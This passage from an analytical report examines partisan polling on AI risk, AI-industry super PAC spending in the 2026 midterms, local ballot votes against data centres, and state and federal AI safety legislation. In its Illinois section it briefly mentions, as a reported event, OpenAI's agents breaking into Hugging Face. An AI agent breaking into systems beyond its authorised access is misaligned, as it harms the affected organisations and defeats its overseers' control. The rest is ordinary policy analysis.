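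Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows Democrats slightly more negative about AI in February and March 2026. A Fox News poll published on 28 May asked whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that in June the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. The table lists these surveys by date, as far as the dates are known.

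| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety rules, even if development is slower | 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Distrust AI companies to prioritise safety | November 2025 | 78% | 58% | 20 |
| Negative about AI | February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% | 7 |
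| Put the public interest before innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Review advanced models before release | June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Prioritise safety over innovation | 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The gap on whether safety or the public interest should come before innovation was six points in May and seven in September, so Trump's posts had not visibly divided voters on that principle, at least within two days.

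The gap between the parties on how serious the danger is does seem to have widened, from two points in October 2025, when Eom and colleagues asked about risk to society, to 24 points in YouGov's September poll. Both figures count only people who chose the strongest answers. But the pollsters and questions differed, and the parties already disagreed on some questions about AI before the dispute, with a 20-point gap over AI companies in November 2025.

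YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* allows a better comparison because it uses one pollster's figures from 2023 to 2026. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, so the gap came almost entirely from rising concern among liberals. These are ideological groups rather than parties, but most liberals vote Democratic and most conservatives vote Republican.

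Opinion on global warming split in much the same way between 1998 and 2008. In both cases, the figures don't show why conservatives stayed where they were. They may have considered the same news and found it unconvincing, or cues from Republican politicians may have prevented a rise. The gap built up over three years, so a few days of presidential posts cannot be its main cause.

In November 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about regulating AI. Majorities of both parties' supporters gave the same answer, and the gap between the parties was only nine points. On a similar question about regulating business in general, the gap was 34 points and the two majorities gave opposite answers. The gap on AI could therefore grow a great deal if Republicans come to see AI rules as ordinary business regulation, even without any new argument about how dangerous AI is.

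Trump's ratings on AI were poor before, during and after the dispute. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on the day of his posts, found that 57% said he had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March. AP-NORC found 67% disapproval in late September. In November, Reuters/Ipsos found that 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved. AP-NORC had surveyed all adults, and pollsters differ in how hard they press people who are unsure, so the lower November figure doesn't show that his ratings improved.

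### Opinion outside the United States

Voters in other countries heard many of the same warnings, but few of them take cues from Republicans or Democrats. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, reported that worry had risen in Britain too. This suggests the news was enough to alarm people, regardless of what American politicians said about one another.

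Concern about AI also varied between countries long before the dispute. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. The median was 34%. American party politics can't explain why Italians were about as worried as Americans, or why South Koreans were so much less worried.

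National averages cannot show whether other countries' parties are dividing over AI. To find out in Britain, a pollster would have to ask Labour and Conservative voters the same question before and after September, then compare the change with the American one. Trump's posts would be a poor explanation for the American change if the gap between left and right grew as much in Britain as in the United States, and a better explanation, though not the only one, if it grew only in the United States.

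The British gap might well grow without any help from Trump, since climate change also divided left from right in several countries.

### What it would take to show that Trump moved opinion

Navigator's polls seem to offer a before-and-after test of whether Republicans listened to Trump. In the September survey, 47% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 48% unfavourably. In early October, after Trump's posts, 54% viewed it favourably and 39% unfavourably. Net favourability rose by 16 points, from −1 to +15, as one would expect if they had listened to him.

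But it had been +17 in December 2025, so Republicans may have returned to their usual view after a bad month for the industry. With about 400 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points even before weighting, which usually increases it. Republicans could also have come to like AI more, for example after starting to use a chatbot at work, without becoming less worried about catastrophe.

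That month voters heard about Coxon, the hacks, the executives' calls for a slowdown, Trump's posts, the Assembly and the voluntary safeguards, often in the same news reports. Their effects are also hard to separate, because any of them could have moved opinion and some could have cancelled others out. The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was 63% in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. Perhaps opinion didn't change, or perhaps Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, because Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers.

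Each of these polls also questioned different people, so the results can change even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. Suppose 100 people call themselves Republicans and 50 of them fear AI. Trump's posts annoy ten of those 50, who start calling themselves independents. The next poll finds 90 Republicans, of whom 40, or 44%, fear AI, so Republican concern appears to have fallen by six points.

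A panel study would remove this problem because researchers question the same people repeatedly. They can record each person's party in August and keep that person in the same group afterwards. They can also see changes that averages hide. If concern among Republicans fell from 50% to 45%, a panel would show whether 5% of Republicans had stopped worrying and none had started, or 20% had stopped and 15% had started. The second pattern would mean that opinion was still very unsettled.

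A panel could also compare people who heard about Trump's posts with people who did not. If concern fell from 50% to 40% among Republicans who had heard about them and from 48% to 46% among those who had not, the eight-point difference between the two drops would be a rough estimate of the posts' effect. The estimate would be rough because people who follow Trump closely also hear from Sacks, watch different news and may have been about to change their minds anyway.

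An experiment would come closer to showing a cause. Researchers could describe the same testing rule to all participants but tell a randomly chosen half that Trump supports it. In existing polls, 77% of Republicans backed testing in May, when ARI called it a plan Trump was considering, and 64% backed a formal review in June, when the AI Policy Institute described it as something the government might create. Trump's name may account for some of the 13-point difference. But ARI also told people that the tests would look for national security risks, and many Republicans would welcome such tests from any president.

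## Whether public concern has produced votes and laws

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want rules for AI, but governments often disregard majorities of that size. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, and more often on prominent issues.

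Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), they studied government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada alongside polls that asked whether it should rise or fall. When people wanted more spending than they were getting, governments tended to raise it, and the demand for more then fell. A simplified version of their model is:

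change in policy = *b* × (policy the public wants − policy it has)

The number *b* measures how strongly officials respond, and it tends to be larger for issues that people care about. Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 100, the public wants 60 and the current rules are at 20. If few people rank AI as an important issue and *b* is 0.05, the rules tighten by two points in a year. If AI is a leading issue and *b* is 0.25, they tighten by ten. The public wants the same level of strictness in both cases, so no one could predict which would happen from a poll about its preferences.

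Under the model, if a modest law satisfies part of the public's demand, there will be less pressure for the next one. This is awkward for campaigners who treat the modest law as a first step.

Even these findings may overstate how responsive governments are to public opinion. Jason Barabas argues in *Democracy's Denominator* (2016) that pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, so studies based on polls leave out many decisions that no poll covered.

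### How high AI ranked by November 2026

McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. In 2025, about 1% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem. By autumn 2026, AI had clearly become more important to the public, though how much more depends on the poll question.

*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures from AP-NORC and Gallup. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites a poll for NBC News, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) includes a post-election result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

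| Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, exit poll | Data centres were a major factor in my vote | over 50% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | AI is among the most important issues for my vote | 35% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Building data centres is extremely important to my vote | 30% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI is what drove my vote | 1% |

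These results are compatible, because a voter can call data centres a major factor and still care more about other issues. In the AP-NORC survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran, so most people must have named several issues. When voters had to pick only one, almost none picked AI.

The low figures matter more to a politician when AI conflicts with another issue. A voter who wants safety tests but cares most about grocery prices will probably forgive a senator who opposes the tests. The high figures matter when there is no competing issue, because a politician who opposes a popular rule then loses a few votes and gains none.

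### What the super PACs' money bought

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their critics spent heavily. Leading the Future, the network backed by OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

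News reports often combined the AI groups' spending with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which was much larger. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $250 million from the two industries. They had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. But more than $64 million of the money spent on losing sides came from the cryptocurrency industry and was used against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who won a Senate seat. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, reports that the AI groups themselves spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to White's tracker.

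Much of that went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could call this a victory, since it had made an example of a legislator who regulated AI, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

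The AI groups then mostly avoided close contests. Five days before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table lists the AI money in White's rundown of competitive races. Some of that money went to primaries earlier in the year.

| Race | AI money | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
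| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
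| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, from Public First | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, from Public First | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |

The table gives little support for Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans lost eight of the nine races, and Public First had supported one of the losing Republicans, so the results follow party much more closely than positions on AI. Graham's opponent did make AI an issue by calling her "Data Center Darline", but Graham might have lost without the nickname, because it was a terrible year for Republicans.

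The opposite claim, that the industry's money usually wins, relies on safe seats, where donors can back candidates who are certain to win. The clearest example in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, is the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future's general-election spending, about $10 million, also went mostly to safe seats. These donations may still buy goodwill from members of Congress, so the money shouldn't be judged by election results alone.

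The advertisements make it even harder to read the results as a verdict on AI. In the Illinois primaries, groups funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries (Fortune, 2026). A vote won by such an advertisement doesn't show what the voter thinks about AI. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

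### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes on data centres produced a much clearer result. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) describes 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed construction. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review large developments. Six earlier votes in 2026 had also gone against data centres.

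Nine of the 41 measures were not binding, and local votes tend to happen where opponents are already organised. But the opposition is national. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, and 48% were strongly opposed. It also crosses party lines. In CBS's exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby, and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the panel Mills describes that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that passed restrictions.

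Voters' reasons were mostly practical. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and pressure on the grid. According to *Reason*, the main worry is electricity prices. None of these concerns is about an AI system escaping its makers' control.

Some of the anger went beyond utility bills. People in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used to spy on the public. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Persily thought that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had made these anxieties worse. If he is right, warnings about AI contributed to votes against data centres, though most of the people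 who gave the warnings wanted something else.

### What the voters' mandate was for

A ban on data centres in one Ohio town doesn't require a company to test its models. It could slow AI development slightly if enough towns followed, which campaigners for a halt may welcome, but the company can usually build in another town. Officials would have a mandate to regulate frontier models only if voters wanted that and officials knew they did.

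The Democrats' victory is weak evidence of such a mandate because it had many other causes. A month before the election, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% of Americans approved of Trump and that 44% of registered voters considered their vote a vote against him. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue, so a Democratic lead on AI would not be remarkable.

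The campaign group Climate Power publicised a poll in which voters in battleground areas favoured Democrats on data centres by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). CBS also says that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted Democratic. But if 54% of all voters had chosen Democrats for reasons unrelated to data centres, 54% of opponents would have voted Democratic too. To show a benefit, a pollster would have to compare opponents and supporters of data centres who were otherwise alike, including in their views of Trump.

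Election results give mixed evidence on whether opposing data centres helps candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. But Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could not stand out by attacking them. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try the subject.

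Cygnal's poll came closest to asking about a mandate. AI had driven only 1% of votes, but when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Cygnal didn't ask whether people wanted a crackdown at all. Even so, the answers suggest that voters would put up little resistance to politicians who regulate AI companies, though they wouldn't put much pressure on them to do it.

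### How three states passed laws

Most American law on AI comes from the states. McGuire counted more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025. Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, all before the warnings of September 2026.

Experts had the most influence on California's SB 53. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two colleagues, to recommend a better approach. After they published their report in June 2025, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, rewrote SB 53 to follow it. The law requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Lobbying also shaped the bill. Anthropic supported it, several technology trade groups opposed it, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits.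 Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in both houses, so they did not need Republican votes.

Public concern probably mattered less than the changes in the later bill and the advice behind it. Most Californians told pollsters they favoured AI safety rules, but they had said the same about SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The warnings of 2023 still had some influence, because they helped persuade the people who wrote SB 1047, and the fight over that bill led to the expert report. That influence came through legislators and academics, and the public was mostly not involved.

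New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence that the parties can agree. In June 2025 the state senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 and the assembly by 119 to 22. Republicans held 22 senate seats, so at least 17 of them voted for it. The companies had more success with the governor, Kathy Hochul, who negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. The changes brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

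Bores's later defeat does not show that voters disliked the law, since the winner also favoured AI safety. But other legislators will have noticed that writing it made him the target of an $8.1 million campaign. If that frightens them, Leading the Future's spending may have influenced AI legislation as well as one New York race.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The legislature usually ends its regular session in May, so members had probably voted before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also had two similar laws to copy, which makes a bill easier to draft and harder to call extreme. Democrats controlled both houses and the governor's office.

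Legislators in California and New York voted for AI safety bills when hardly any Americans named AI as the country's top problem. This is better evidence for quiet persuasion than for a mass movement. However, public opinion may have helped by making it politically safe to vote yes. Getting 17 Republican senators to support New York's RAISE Act would have been harder if their voters had thought AI safety was a Democratic cause.

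The same history shows the limits of passive support. Between introduction and signing, California's bill lost its audit requirement and New York's lost most of its fines, even though worry about AI was rising nationally in those months. If public pressure had been driving the bills, they would probably have become stricter or at least stayed the same.

### What happened in Washington

The December 2025 executive order targeting state AI laws went against public opinion and came only months after 99 senators rejected a ban on such laws. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, championed the order. It needed no vote, so no member of Congress had to defend it.

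Public concern did influence the order. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare state rules on child safety and most rules on data centres, the two AI subjects that anger voters most. According to McGuire, the White House's policy framework of March 2026 would also override state regulation while supporting some federal measures to protect children. The exceptions therefore covered harms that people could see, while state laws on catastrophic risk remained a target.

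The federal bills before Congress in autumn 2026 came from different kinds of pressure.

| Bill | Main source of support | Sponsors' parties |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for loss of control | Experts' warnings about catastrophe | Both |
| Ban on AI companions for minors | Parents and child-safety groups | Both |
| Halt to new data centres | Local opposition and the left | Democrats, with an independent |
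| Great American AI Act | Companies that want one national rule, and some safety experts | – |

A bill's sponsors are a poor guide to how their parties would vote, because two senators can introduce almost any bill. The Senate's lopsided votes on the ban on state AI laws and on fake intimate images are not much better, because neither measure required AI companies to change how they train or test models.

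The people elected in November take their seats in January 2027, when any bill the old Congress has not passed will lapse. The elections could still affect how sitting members voted on AI that autumn, because politicians often change their positions before an election to avoid losing it. Mamo noticed this with data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more sceptical of them as election day approached. Mamo had not seen their private polling, so he could only infer why.

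The effect may come sooner in the states. By Bonatesta's count two days after the election, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and were on course to hold most state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. If more states then pass AI safety laws, part of the cause will be that voters replaced Republicans with Democrats, who tend to favour regulation, over issues such as prices and the war with Iran.

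### How to tell whether a warning caused a law

A law that follows a warning may have had other causes, such as an expert report, a company that wanted the rule, a change of party control or another state's example. To show that public warnings mattered, researchers would need evidence that voters became more concerned after the warning, that legislators learned of that concern, and that some of them then supported a bill they would otherwise have opposed.

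Legislators' records can help test the last two links. The case that public concern influenced the outcome is fairly strong if members asked for polling on AI, received many letters about extinction and switched their votes soon afterwards, but weak if the sponsor had finished the draft before the warning and nobody switched. Speeches are less useful, because a senator who supports a bill for other reasons will still quote a frightening warning in its favour.

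A better way to estimate a warning's effect is to compare places where people heard a lot about it with places where they heard little. Suppose that after a warning, support for a testing bill rises from 30% to 45% among legislators whose voters heard a lot about it, and from 30% to 40% among those whose voters heard little. A rough estimate of the warning's effect is five points, since support rose ten points even where voters heard little. This method is hard to apply to September 2026 because news of Coxon's resignation reached the whole country at once.

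An experiment could test whether legislators respond to public concern about AI once they know about it. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a budget proposal and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Researchers could do the same with a bill on frontier AI.

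To test the warnings, a group such as MIRI could choose at random which state legislative districts see its advertisements. Researchers would then poll voters in every district, count their letters to legislators and compare how the legislators voted on a bill about AI risk. If voters who lived where the advertisements ran were more worried, but their legislators were no more likely to support the bill, the warnings would have persuaded people without affecting the law. If only Democratic legislators became more likely to support it, the warnings would have won the bill some votes while helping to divide the parties.
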